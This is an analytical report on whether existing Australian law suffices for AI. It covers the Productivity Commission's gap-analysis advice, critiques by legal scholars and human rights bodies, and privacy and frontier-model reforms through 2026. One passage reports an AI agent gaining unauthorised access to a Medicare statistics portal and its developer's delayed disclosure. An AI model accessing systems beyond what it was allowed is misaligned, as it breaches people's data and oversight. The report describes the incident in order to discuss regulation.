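# Is existing Australian law enough for AI? Legal scholars and human rights bodies on the Productivity Commission's gap analysis

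## What did the Productivity Commission propose, and what has the government done since?

Australia has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and public agencies that use it must follow existing laws on consumer protection, privacy, discrimination and crime, as well as the rules of particular industries such as medicine and finance. Ministers, businesses, lawyers and human rights bodies disagree over whether that is enough. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, the Australian Government's independent economic advisory body, advised the government to look for gaps in existing law first, and to write law specifically for AI only as a last resort. Legal scholars and human rights bodies disputed parts of that advice, and government policy has changed twice since.

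### The inquiry

The advice came from an inquiry into data and digital technology, one of five on productivity growth that the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, requested in December 2024. Commissioners Stephen King and Julie Abramson published an interim report in August 2025 and received more than 700 submissions in response. Their final report, the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), is dated 10 December 2025. Its other chapters cover copyright, data sharing, privacy and financial reporting.

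Chalmers had asked for reforms that would raise productivity, and the Productivity Commission began its case for restraint with the gains it expected from AI. It judged that AI would probably lift multifactor productivity (output per unit of combined labour and capital) by more than 2.3% over the next decade, worth about $116 billion in extra GDP. It attached "considerable uncertainty" to the figure, and estimates in the studies it drew on range from 0.5% to 13%. It argued that badly designed regulation could forfeit part of the gain. Its main evidence came from the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. After the law took effect, European firms cut their data storage by 26% and venture investment in technology fell by 24%, both relative to the United States. The Productivity Commission conceded that most of this evidence is short-term and that firms may since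 have adapted. A privacy law is also an imperfect guide to what an AI law would do.

Australian businesses also complained about the uncertainty. The Australian Information Industry Association described a "wait-and-see" effect on investment while the government decided what to do. MYOB, which sells accounting software, wanted to know the timeline, the definition of high risk and who in the supply chain would be legally responsible. Montu, a healthcare company, feared overreach but added that an absence of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". These complaints are reasons to either drop the law or finish it, rather than leave it half-made. The Productivity Commission thought that finishing it would create new uncertainty, because the courts might have to test any new law and it could overlap with existing rules.

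### What a gap analysis involves

In Recommendation 1.1, the Productivity Commission told the government to "complete, publish and act on" the reviews of gaps in existing law already under way, and to start reviews immediately where none had begun. The Commission used "gap analysis" to mean examining one use of AI at a time through a fixed sequence of steps. Software that screens job applicants can serve as an example.

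1. The reviewers establish how employers use such software now, or are likely to use it soon.
2. They estimate the additional risk of harm. The baseline is what happens without AI, so the measure is how much more discrimination the software causes than human recruiters already do. They also ask which parties, from developer to employer, can influence that risk.
3. They check whether existing law covers the additional risk, perhaps with clearer guidance or stronger enforcement.
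4. If it does not, they work out how to change the existing law so that it does.

The Productivity Commission considers few of AI's risks wholly new. In its view, AI mostly makes existing harms easier to commit and larger in scale, and regulators should concentrate on the added risk. Under a strict reading of that test, a hiring tool that discriminates exactly as much as the people it replaces poses no additional risk, even if those people discriminated heavily. But the Commission left some room to consider such cases, because its questions for reviewers include whether AI highlights existing flaws in a legal framework.

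Whichever agency or regulator knows the field would do the work, in consultation with industry, consumers and outside experts, and the reviews would eventually cover most areas of civil and criminal law. The government had set aside just under $40 million over five years in its 2024–25 budget for policy on safe and responsible AI, including work to clarify and strengthen existing laws. By December 2025 the Productivity Commission knew of three completed reviews, by the health department, the Treasury and the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. It offered the TGA's review as a template, though that review concentrated on a single piece of legislation and many of its findings called for further review and consultation. The Productivity Commission suggested that later reviews specify the harm each change would address and who should do any follow-up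 work. It also sorted the gaps that reviewers might find into four types.

### Technology-neutral law and the last resort

Under Recommendation 1.2, if a review finds a gap, governments should adapt existing law where they can. Failing that, they should write technology-neutral law, which addresses a harm whatever technology causes it. They should use AI-specific regulation only where existing law cannot be adapted enough and a technology-neutral rule would be unworkable or too weak. The Productivity Commission expressly applied this order of preference to economy-wide schemes, naming the European Union's AI Act and the Australian Government's earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails. It accepted that some AI-specific legislation might eventually be necessary.

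It uses the same hiring example to argue for technology-neutral laws. A law against discriminating between job applicants applies whether the bias comes from a manager or a program. Banning only discrimination by AI would leave a loophole for anyone who gets the same result another way, discourage employers from adopting AI even where the old method does as much damage, and become outdated as soon as another technology comes along. Parliament had recently used a neutral law to address a problem that AI made worse. AI made fake sexual images of real people easy to produce, and a 2024 amendment made it a crime to share sexual images without consent, whether the images are real or fake.

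The Productivity Commission acknowledged that technology-neutral law does not always work, and gave motor vehicles as an example. A car model must meet the Australian Design Rules, a set of technical standards specific to vehicles, before anyone can import it into Australia. The government had judged that general law could not deal well enough with defects and malfunctions in vehicle design. This is a substantial concession, because design rules bind the supplier before anyone is hurt, which is also what advocates of AI-specific regulation want. The Productivity Commission therefore did not object in principle to preventive rules for a particular technology, but it objected that nobody had yet shown, harm by harm, that AI needed them.

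The Productivity Commission also saw no international model to copy. Australia imports most of its AI, which is a reason to keep its rules close to those of other countries, but the Commission found no consensus among the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Jurisdictions with broad AI laws, chiefly the European Union's members, made up about 35% of the group's GDP. Those that had passed no AI law made up 49%, and the rest had narrow ones.

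### The mandatory guardrails

The Productivity Commission most wanted to stop the Australian government's own proposal for mandatory AI guardrails. In August 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published ten voluntary guardrails for organisations that build or use AI, drawing on international standards for risk management. They covered matters such as planning for risks, testing models and being open about data. A month later the government proposed ten binding guardrails for developers and deployers of AI in high-risk settings. These differed from the voluntary set mainly in the last item, under which organisations would have to undergo assessments certifying that they complied, instead of consulting stakeholders.

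The Productivity Commission supported the guardrails as voluntary guidance, especially for small businesses without their own risk procedures. It objected to making them mandatory on three grounds.

The Productivity Commission wanted the government to look to existing law first. The mandatory guardrails would have applied to every high-risk use of AI, and the Commission thought the government had ignored both the law already covering those uses and the option of new technology-neutral law. A bank or a hospital might have had to follow two sets of rules for the same risk.

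The Productivity Commission also objected that the high-risk category was too broad. The proposal suggested treating every general-purpose model above some technical threshold as inherently high risk, but did not specify the threshold. Everyday tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok could have been classed as high risk. A better definition might have resolved this objection.

The remaining, more fundamental objection was that the guardrails regulated processes (risk management, testing, transparency) instead of outcomes, so an organisation could follow every step and still cause harm. Where a regulator already demanded similar steps, as for medical devices, a second set would add cost without improving safety. Supporters of the guardrails replied that existing law cannot be enforced against AI without such duties, an argument about liability and proof. The Productivity Commission answered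 that this "is not true for all laws", conceding that it may be true for some.

### Who wanted to wait

Most participants supported the gap analyses proposed in the interim report of August 2025, but they split over whether binding rules should wait for the results. In its final report, the Productivity Commission listed ten bodies that favoured delaying mandatory rules, including the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Council of Australia, Amazon, National Australia Bank and the Minerals Council of Australia. It listed fourteen that disagreed, many because they thought AI was moving too fast for the community to go without dedicated legislation. The fourteen included the Australian Council of Trade Unions, the United Workers Union, Electronic Frontiers Australia and several child-protection groups. The Australian Research Data Commons, Free TV Australia and the Law Council of Australia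 supported gap analyses but had reservations about pausing the guardrails or other AI-specific law.

| Position on delay, as the Productivity Commission sorted it | Bodies listed |
|---|---|
| For delaying mandatory rules until gap analyses were complete | 10 |
| Against delay | 14 |
| For gap analyses, with reservations about a pause | 3 |

Those 27 names are a small part of more than 700 submissions, many of which dealt with copyright or other subjects. They show which groups agreed with each other, but little about how common each view was. The split closely follows the groups' interests, with employers and industry on one side and unions and advocacy groups on the other.

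Four bodies matter most to the legal argument. The Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney wanted a quick gap analysis to run in parallel with the guardrails. One of its co-directors, Edward Santow, was Human Rights Commissioner from 2016 to 2021. The Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a university research network, argued that existing law needs an overarching AI statute to work. The Law Council of Australia is the national body for the legal profession, and the Australian Human Rights Commission (the Human Rights Commission) is the national human rights body. Only the Law Council appears in the three lists, although the Productivity Commission discussed HTI and ADM+S elsewhere in its report.

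### Government policy since December 2025

The government had dropped the mandatory guardrails before the final report appeared. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on what it called Australia's "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks" to deal with harms from AI. The Productivity Commission welcomed the change and asked the government to commit explicitly to using technology-specific regulation only as a last resort. In its response to a Senate committee on AI, public by April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) still held that established laws would "remain the foundation" for addressing AI risks.

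On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Albanese announced in a University of Sydney speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, that the government would legislate a set of "clear, consistent and mandatory" Australian Standards for AI and aim to bring the bill to Parliament early in 2027. He also set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate work that ministers had until then handled sector by sector. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, called the announcement a "significant policy pivot" in *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

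The pivot concerned the standards Albanese described, which would govern where companies build large data centres, how much power and water those centres use, and whether developers may train AI on Australian books, music and journalism without the creators' control. These standards would do little for someone a hiring program had wrongly rejected. Albanese also said he did not want to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk". For harms to individuals, ministers kept largely to reforming general law. In a joint release published by the Attorney-General's Department in July, they promised to consult on a second round of privacy reform, examine consumer law and work on AI safety in the workplace. They also promised a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies responsible for designing for safety.

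National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets the state and territory leaders, considered the plan on 26 August. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed that the effects of large data centres on energy, water and land need managing, and that the federal government confirmed it intended to legislate in early 2027. In September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) opened a consultation on the same subjects, data centres and the conditions for training AI. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026) describes the new standards as a complement to the National AI Plan, so the government did not yet regard the plan as superseded.

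A security incident then brought AI safety into government policy. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent developed by the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, and later apologised for the breach and its slow response. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (McGuirk, 2026) reported that it was not clear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason, Albanese gave no direct reply, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He called the direct consequences minor. The legal doubt is more awkward than those consequences for anyone who relies on existing law, because it came to light through an accident rather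 than a review.

The government commissioned a rapid review in September, and on 10 November it published the 18 recommendations and accepted them all. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), they include considering a duty on AI companies to report cyber incidents and "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct by a model that conflicts with its developer's intentions. Another is to consider criminal law reform, and Information Age reported that the options include an offence of failing to prevent harm, for a company that develops a harmful model and does not take reasonable steps to stop it. The government has agreed only to consider these measures, which commits it to rather little.

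The accompanying announcement was more definite. Albanese proposed six safety and security duties for companies developing the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, and a new regulator with power to impose significant penalties. According to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the requirements include risk assessments, security controls throughout development and deployment, third-party evaluation of models, continuing disclosure of safety frameworks, and reports to the government when something goes wrong.

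These would be AI-specific rules, and most of them would regulate process, which the Productivity Commission had criticised in the guardrails a year earlier. The November duties would also be much narrower than the 2024 guardrails, which would have covered any organisation deploying AI in a high-risk setting, such as an employer or a hospital. The duties would apply only to the few companies that build frontier models, and would leave everyone else's use of AI to the general law.

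Parliament had enacted none of the November package when reports on it appeared later that month. The headline of Mills's *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (2026) says that Australia "legislates" six obligations, but the article itself expects legislation in early 2027. On 10 November, EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had set no date for introducing a bill. The regulator was still only a plan ten days later (EconoTimes, *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident*, 2026). Albanese set the early-2027 target in July for the Australian Standards for AI, and the government plans to put the safety duties under those standards.

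## Which gaps in Australian law had already been found?

Government reviewers and human rights bodies had been documenting gaps in Australian law for at least four years before the Productivity Commission called for more reviews in December 2025. By December 2026, Parliament had closed a few of those gaps and the government had drafted legislation for others, but some had led only to recommendations.

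### Four types of gap

The Productivity Commission sorted the gaps that AI can open into four types and suggested a response to each.

| Type of gap | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| AI creates a new harm, or makes a rare one common | New technology-neutral law, or AI-specific regulation if that is unworkable or too weak |
| The law covers the harm but may not apply when AI is involved | Amend the law to make clear that it applies |
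| The law applies, but AI makes the harm much more likely | Better enforcement or higher penalties, then technology-specific law if those fail |
| The law applies, but AI makes it hard to establish who is liable | Depends on the law; a gap analysis should show whether it needs an AI-specific rule |

Sexual deepfakes are its example of a rare harm that became common. The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 made it an offence to share sexual images without consent. This is the clearest case of technology-neutral law closing a gap, but also an easy one, because hardly anyone disputes the harm and prosecutors need only find the person who shared the image. The offence places no design duties on the company whose software produced the image.

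Treasury and the TGA, the medicines regulator, both found laws whose wording may not fit AI. Treasury reviewed the Australian Consumer Law, the national consumer rights statute, which places some obligations on a product's "manufacturer". One company may train an AI model, another build it into a device and a third sell the device. Treasury concluded that the definition of "manufacturer" might need amending to clarify what these businesses must do.

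The TGA had similar doubts about "manufacturer" in the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989, and about "sponsor", the term for whoever is legally responsible for supplying a medical product in Australia. Otherwise it judged the Act "largely appropriate" for products that use AI. It consulted the public and grouped its findings by where a change would be needed, such as in the Act, the regulations or official guidance, so readers can trace each finding to a particular rule. That helps explain why the Productivity Commission recommends the review as a template. But suppliers of medical products already have to manage risks and test what they supply, so the TGA's favourable verdict is weak evidence about fields such as recruitment, where no regulator approves software before employers use it.

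Fraud is a harm that the law already covers but that AI can make worse. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), writing for HTI in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, reported that Australians lost $2.7 billion to scams in 2023 and just over $2 billion in 2024. Losses then rose by more than 25% in the first four months of 2025, an increase they linked to AI based on a trade news report. Dealing with this doesn't require a new definition of fraud, though the police and regulators may need more money.

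People sometimes disagree about whether a gap exists. Under the Fair Work Act, workplace agreements must require employers to consult employees about major changes likely to affect them significantly, and the awards that set minimum conditions contain similar clauses. Unions told the Productivity Commission that these clauses are inadequate when an employer brings in AI, while employer groups have argued that they are adequate. The Commission recorded the disagreement but did not settle it.

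### Decisions made by software

The Human Rights Commission conducted one of the broadest early reviews while Santow was Human Rights Commissioner. Farthing, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights and Technology Final Report*, combined their own research with public consultation, and outside experts reviewed their work. They started from international human rights law and asked what protection people would need when AI helps make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A Productivity Commission gap analysis instead starts from a use of AI and measures the harm it adds. Starting from rights is more likely to find gaps that existed before AI, such as the lack of a statutory right to sue over a serious invasion of privacy.

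Of the 38 recommendations, 15 concerned technology for people with disability. The most demanding of the others dealt with government decisions. Farthing and colleagues wanted legislation requiring every federal agency to assess the effect on human rights before using AI to make administrative decisions. The agency would have to tell people that it had used AI and how they could challenge the result. Anyone already entitled to reasons for a decision would also get a technical explanation that an expert could check, and people could ask an independent tribunal to reconsider the decision on its merits. Farthing and colleagues also proposed amending the Acts Interpretation Act to state that a "decision" includes one made by automation or AI, which would have addressed the same kind of wording problem that Treasury and the TGA later found.

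Farthing and colleagues wanted the government only to encourage companies to assess effects on human rights, but to require them to notify people when AI materially influenced a significant decision about them. They also proposed a presumption that whoever is responsible for a decision is liable for it, however they made it. If a company's technology prevented it from producing information a court had ordered, the court could draw an adverse inference. HTI included the presumption in its 2025 proposal for framework legislation, so it evidently thought the gap was still open.

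They also proposed an AI Safety Commissioner to advise government and business and to build other regulators' expertise. By December 2025 the government had established an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test AI and to work with regulators. The Human Rights Commission had asked for something stronger, a statutory office independent of government and required to consider AI's effects on vulnerable people. Its 2023 submission on human rights-centred AI raised concerns including privacy, algorithmic discrimination and automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine.

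In the same year, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended similar protections after investigating a federal program that did not use AI. The program used a crude calculation to issue debt notices to welfare recipients, many of whom did not owe the money. The commission called for a consistent legal framework for automated decision-making by government. Agencies would have to give people a clear way to seek review, explain in plain language how the automation works, and make their rules and algorithms available for experts to examine.

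Robodebt does not fit well into any of the four types, because each type concerns what AI adds. The harm came from simple automation without adequate controls, and a law limited to AI would not have covered it. That supports the preference for technology-neutral law, but suggests that a review confined to AI could overlook serious gaps. In September 2025, Davis and colleagues listed the framework among the reforms that the government had not yet made but could begin immediately.

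### Facial recognition

Farthing and colleagues also recommended that federal, state and territory governments legislate on facial recognition and other biometric systems, which identify people by their physical characteristics. The laws would apply where a system contributed to legally significant decisions or posed a high risk to human rights, as in policing. They recommended a moratorium on those uses until the laws took effect.

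HTI took up the idea in 2022 with a model law for facial recognition. Developers and users would have to assess the risk of each application, and the legal limits would tighten as the risk rose. The same software can unlock a phone or pick one person out of a crowd, so a single rule for every use would be too strict or too lax. HTI argued that facial recognition needed its own law because Parliament had not written existing law with widespread use of the technology in mind. Privacy law relies heavily on notice and consent, but a camera can capture a face from a distance without either.

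HTI thought facial recognition already justified a technology-specific law, but it did not advocate AI-specific regulation in general. In 2025 Davis and colleagues supported targeted, technology-neutral reform by default, with technology-specific law only where neutral law was unlikely to work. The Productivity Commission's order of preference is almost the same.

The government has since preferred a general approach. It published its 2026 privacy proposals amid public concern about smart glasses that can record and analyse what the wearer sees. In *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*, Ford took the proposals as a sign that regulation will focus less on individual technologies and more on whether an organisation handles personal information fairly. Facial recognition would then fall under a broad standard, without the specific limits that HTI had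 drafted.

### The privacy dispute

Privacy law has been through review, objection, revised advice and draft legislation. The Privacy Act 1988 applies to federal agencies and most organisations with annual turnover above $3 million. Many of its 13 Australian Privacy Principles depend on telling people what will happen to their information or asking for their consent. The Productivity Commission cited evidence that the average privacy policy is 6,876 words long, and that reading every policy a consumer encounters would take nearly 46 hours a month. HTI agreed that consent had become a poor safeguard but disagreed with the Commission about the remedy.

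The Attorney-General's Department had already proposed a fair and reasonable test in its Privacy Act Review report, dated 2022. Organisations would have to act fairly and reasonably when they collect, use or disclose personal information, even if the person has consented. A recruiter, for example, might not be able to justify feeding applicants' social media posts into a screening program merely because they had ticked a consent box. In September 2023 the government committed to implementing most of the review's proposals, but the first batch, which Parliament passed late in 2024, did not include the test.

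In its interim report of August 2025, the Productivity Commission recommended an "alternative compliance pathway" that would let organisations satisfy new criteria based on outcomes instead of following the existing rules. It also advised the government against a right to erasure, which would let people require an organisation to delete their personal information. The Commission said compliance would cost too much for an uncertain benefit.

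Davis and colleagues called the pathway speculative and untested. They argued that the review, after years of consultation, had already answered the consent problem with the fair and reasonable test. They also disputed the Productivity Commission's description of the Act as a set of prescriptive controls, because the Act's principles are meant to apply flexibly in different settings. They said businesses that understood the current system would have to pay to learn another, and they expected the change to weaken people's privacy. An optional pathway does carry that risk, since each company could choose whichever requirements were easier to meet.

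The two sides also counted the costs differently. The Productivity Commission put the direct cost of privacy compliance at about $2 billion a year for the roughly 10,000 affected firms with turnover of at least $50 million. Davis and colleagues objected that the Commission's interim analysis left out the cost of failing to protect privacy. They cited an IBM report that put the average cost of a data breach to an Australian organisation at $4.03 million, up 32% in five years. Nobody in the exchange estimated how many breaches a particular privacy rule prevents, so the figures cannot be compared. HTI overstated its case when it claimed there was "little, if any, evidence" that laws such as the European one stifle innovation. The Productivity Commission had cited several studies that found such effects, although most covered only the short term.

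The final report abandoned the optional pathway. The Attorney-General's Department and CSIRO, the national science agency, had warned that a choice of routes could complicate compliance and enforcement. In its place, the Productivity Commission recommended a single duty on every organisation covered by the Act to handle personal information in a way that is "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". The duty would apply whether or not the person had consented. To judge whether an organisation had met it, a court or regulator would consider factors including:

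- proportionality, which weighs the benefit to the organisation against the effect on the person's privacy
- necessity, or whether the organisation needs the information for its functions
- transparency, or whether it has explained clearly what it is doing.

This brought the Productivity Commission much closer to the Privacy Act Review, but they still disagreed about whether to keep the existing rules. The review proposed adding its test to some of the 13 principles and keeping the rest of the system. The Productivity Commission wanted the duty to replace the principles, and suggested a three-year transition. It argued that adding a broad test to a full set of detailed rules would increase the burden on business.

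Replacing the principles could also remove specific entitlements. One principle requires organisations to give people access to their own information on request, with some exceptions. If no code or other law restored that entitlement, a person who was refused access might have to argue that the refusal was unfair. The Productivity Commission expected guidance and industry codes to supply the detail, and suggested paying the privacy regulator to run test cases. It had objected to AI-specific regulation partly because courts might have to work out what new rules meant, and the same objection applies to the duty that would replace the principles.

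The Productivity Commission's evidence of support for its fair and reasonable standard is weaker than it first appears. The Commission reported that submissions clearly backed such a standard, and named ADM+S and the Law Council of Australia among the supporters. But according to a footnote, these comments were about a standard introduced in addition to the existing principles, so they support the review's version at least as much as the Commission's.

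### The draft privacy bill

On 31 August 2026 Attorney-General Michelle Rowland released her department's draft *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* for consultation. The law firm A&O Shearman's *New rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the bill would replace privacy principles 3, 4 and 6 with a fair and reasonable test based on seven factors. Organisations would also need consent to collect sensitive information or trade in personal information. Crompton and Shao (2026), of the consultancy IIS Partners, list factors that include a person's reasonable expectations, the effect on privacy, and whether the organisation collects no more than it needs. Transparency and genuine choice are also factors, but an organisation could no longer rely on them alone.

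The draft falls between the two earlier proposals. It replaces some principles, as the Productivity Commission wanted, but keeps a system of numbered principles and puts the new test inside it. JWS, another law firm, treats the overhaul of the principles as a new change, separate from the reforms lawyers had long expected, in *Second tranche of Australian Privacy Act reform* (2026). But the earlier review supplied 30 of the roughly 40 proposals in the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper, *Privacy Reform* (2026).

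The government also agreed with the review on erasure. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), people could ask large digital platforms, such as social media and search services, to destroy their personal information. This right would be narrower than one against every organisation, and it would apply to companies better able to bear the cost.

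Crompton and Shao thought the new test could improve privacy protection, but stressed that this was only a possibility. Submissions closed on 18 September, and the Attorney-General's Department said the bill was still subject to further government consideration. The bill was still a draft on 25 November, when *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) surveyed the changes facing company boards.

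### The duty to disclose automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies if they use personal information in certain automated decisions. The duty applies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. Parliament enacted the duty in the 2024 package of privacy reforms, which also created a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, as the Human Rights Commission had recommended in 2021. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), announced guidance for organisations in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026).

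The duty covers much more than AI. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* warns businesses that the duty may apply to ordinary software, even where a person makes the final decision. Neely draws the same conclusion from the OAIC's guidance, under which human review of a program's output does not exempt a decision. So an employer cannot avoid disclosure simply by having a manager approve a program's list of rejected applicants.

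The required disclosure is much weaker than what the Human Rights Commission proposed, which was that companies notify each person affected (Farthing and colleagues). From 10 December, a rejected applicant may be able to learn from an employer's privacy policy that it uses such software, but few people read privacy policies, and the employer does not have to tell her that it used the software on her application. Most small businesses will not have to disclose anything, because they fall outside the Act.

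### Where the reforms stood

The table gives the latest known position on each reform up to early December 2026, with an earlier date where the evidence is older.

| Gap | Type | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing sexual deepfakes | Newly common harm | Closed by the 2024 offence |
| No statutory right to sue over serious invasions of privacy | Existed before AI | Closed by the 2024 privacy amendments |
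| Undisclosed automated decisions | Existed before AI | Partly closed from 10 December 2026 |
| Unfair handling of personal information | Covered harm that AI makes more likely | In draft |
| Facial recognition | Covered harm that AI makes more likely | In draft through the general privacy test; HTI's model law not adopted |
| "Manufacturer" in consumer law | Law may not apply to AI | Open; in July 2026 ministers promised to examine consumer law |
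| "Manufacturer" and "sponsor" in medicines law | Law may not apply to AI | Open in December 2025, with consultation planned for 2026 |
| Framework for automated decisions by government | Existed before AI | Open in September 2025 |
| Presumption of liability for automated decisions | Liability hard to establish | Open in September 2025, when HTI proposed it again |

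## Should a gap analysis come before new AI law?

In HTI's submission of 15 September 2025, Davis and colleagues agreed with the Productivity Commission that regulation should be proportionate and based on risk and outcomes, and that technology-neutral reform should be the default. They also supported a gap analysis, but they wanted a much smaller one than the Commission proposed and did not want other reforms to wait for it.

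### Order and scale

Davis and colleagues wrote that checking the whole of Australian law for gaps would be a "Herculean task" and an unnecessary one. They proposed starting with the most serious harms linked to AI and asking how current law deals with each. They expected this to be fairly quick, because it was already largely clear where reform was needed. Their priorities included competition and consumer law, discrimination, online safety, intellectual property and employment. They suggested that the government could meanwhile develop the mandatory guardrails and act on the recommendations it already had on privacy and on automated decisions by its own agencies.

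A month earlier, Santow had argued against waiting in an article for *The Australian* that his university, UTS, republished. He feared that the interim report would encourage policymakers to rush through measures that help AI businesses, while demanding much stronger proof from people already suffering harm than from companies forecasting gains. The report supports his concern about proof, because it put a figure on AI's benefits but, as Davis and colleagues pointed out, gave no comparable estimate of its costs.

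HTI added that Australians could not count on foreign law to protect them in the meantime. Meta had let European users opt out of having their personal data used to train its AI models, but had not offered Australians the same choice because no Australian law required it. That is a good argument for privacy reform, though not for a general AI law.

The final report partly answered the objection about scale by dividing the reviews among agencies, so no single team would have to read the entire statute book. The Productivity Commission called the work urgent but set no date for finishing it. It also wanted the government to consider AI-specific regulation only after completing the reviews and the reforms that followed, which could take many years. For example, the fair and reasonable test for privacy was still only in a draft bill about four years after a review proposed it.

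HTI's quick review has the opposite weakness, because it would mostly find gaps that people already suspect. Davis and colleagues mentioned cyberattacks among the risks that AI makes worse, but did not name criminal law as a priority. The 2026 Medicare breach later raised doubts about that area of law. The Productivity Commission's broader programme had a better chance of finding that gap, provided reviewers got to criminal law in time.

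### The three options

Davis and colleagues described three approaches Australia could take. A deliberately permissive government relies mainly on existing law, waits to see what harm occurs, and sometimes removes protections to speed up adoption. They associated this approach with the US federal government under President Trump. A prescriptive government writes detailed rules for much or all of AI, as the European Union did in its AI Act. HTI preferred a "third way" that would reform existing laws, add flexible framework legislation for high-risk AI, and give regulators more support.

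HTI's preference is less of a compromise than this presentation suggests, because the Productivity Commission had moved closer to it by December 2025. Davis and colleagues had objected to the interim report's proposals on privacy and copyright, and said people had widely read the report as permissive, whether or not the Commission meant it that way. By December the Commission had dropped that privacy proposal and decided that changes to copyright law were premature. The rest of its advice is close to the third way without the framework legislation, so the remaining disagreement was mostly about whether that statute was worth having, and when.

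### Framework legislation

The statute would set default definitions and duties for high-risk AI across the economy, and other laws could depart from them. For example, a hospital might follow the TGA's rules for medical devices instead. HTI argued that amending laws one at a time would produce inconsistent definitions and overlapping duties, which would cost businesses more.

Much of the design came from *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (Farthing, Perry and colleagues 2024), HTI's October submission on the guardrails. At that time HTI took no position on the government's overall mix of technology-neutral and technology-specific reform, and thought either of two legislative models would be suitable. By 2025 it had settled on framework legislation.

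The statute's stated objective would be to protect people from harm and to support innovation that benefits the economy and society. Those aims can conflict, so much depends on how the statute defines risk. In 2024 Farthing and colleagues proposed basing the definition on the human rights that Parliament already recognises in a 2011 Act on the scrutiny of legislation. An organisation would weigh the setting, the public benefits, and the severity and likelihood of effects on people's rights, health and finances. AI used in policing would usually count as riskier than AI in a computer game. Organisations would make this assessment themselves, but could ask an independent authority to review it. The test is flexible but less predictable than a list of high-risk uses, because two employers could assess the same software differently.

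Developers and deployers would then have to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Davis and colleagues described their framework as outcomes-based, yet they said this duty meant complying with "process-based mandatory guardrails". The duty is therefore open to the Productivity Commission's objection to regulating processes. A standard of reasonable steps might be easier on small firms, but courts and regulators would have to decide how much firms had to do.

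The statute would also include a version of the presumption that the Human Rights Commission proposed in 2021, under which whoever is responsible for a decision made using AI is legally liable for its impact. The presumption is rebuttable, so that person can try to prove otherwise. Suppose an employer buys a screening program that marks down older applicants, and it rejects a 56-year-old bookkeeper. The employer blames the software company's scoring system, and the software company blames the settings the employer chose. Under the presumption, the bookkeeper could pursue the employer, which was responsible for deciding whom to interview. The employer would then have to show why it should not be liable.

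This would save her from working out which company was at fault. She would presumably still have to show that the program had discriminated against her, since the presumption is about who is liable for a decision, not whether the decision was unlawful. Davis and colleagues did not say what evidence would rebut the presumption. The Productivity Commission thought any single solution to liability problems would be too rigid, because some high-risk uses raise no doubt about who is liable and others might need more than the guardrails.

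Davis and colleagues named oversight by the relevant regulators as the means of enforcement. The 2024 submission had gone further, proposing a "piggy-back" provision modelled on Victoria's human rights charter. Someone who already had grounds to sue, as the bookkeeper might for age discrimination, could add a claim that the employer had breached the guardrails. No one could sue over the guardrails alone. Farthing and colleagues also suggested reducing the liability of organisations that had complied in good faith, so an employer that had tested the program for age bias might owe the bookkeeper less.

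### HTI's figures

HTI wanted the Productivity Commission to count the costs of AI as carefully as its benefits, and offered some figures of its own. The least convincing figure is for scams. Davis and colleagues suggested that AI could be adding about $500 million a year to Australians' losses, equal to a 25% rise on $2 billion. That estimate is right only if AI caused the whole rise and a four-month trend lasted all year. Yet reported losses had fallen by almost 26% in 2024, when scammers could already use generative AI. Even after a 25% rise, annual losses would be lower than in 2023.

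AI may well be making scams more effective, but these totals cannot show by how much. The Human Technology Institute (HTI) was less careful still in its website summary, *HTI submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), which attributes to AI an increase in scams "costing Australians $2 billion in 2024" without mentioning that losses fell that year.

The comparison with Robodebt is stronger, though Davis and colleagues conceded that the scheme was not an AI system. The government expected it to save $1.7 billion over five years, but it led to $2.4 billion in payouts. Badly governed automation can therefore cost more than it was expected to save, which supports a legal framework for automated decisions by government. Robodebt is much weaker evidence for a statute on high-risk AI. A Dutch case that HTI also cited is more relevant because the system used machine learning.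 It falsely accused families of childcare fraud, affecting 35,000 of them, and cost at least $1.8 billion by the estimates HTI quoted.

HTI also argued that good regulation pays for itself by encouraging employers to adopt AI responsibly, but it misdescribed some of its evidence. Davis and colleagues wrote that organisations which engage their workers on AI get "4.6 times higher top worker performance". Their footnote cites a 2019 blog post about a survey of 1,500 professionals, which found that employees who felt heard were 4.6 times more likely to feel empowered to do their best work. By that description, the survey measured how employees felt about their work, not their performance or the effect of AI.

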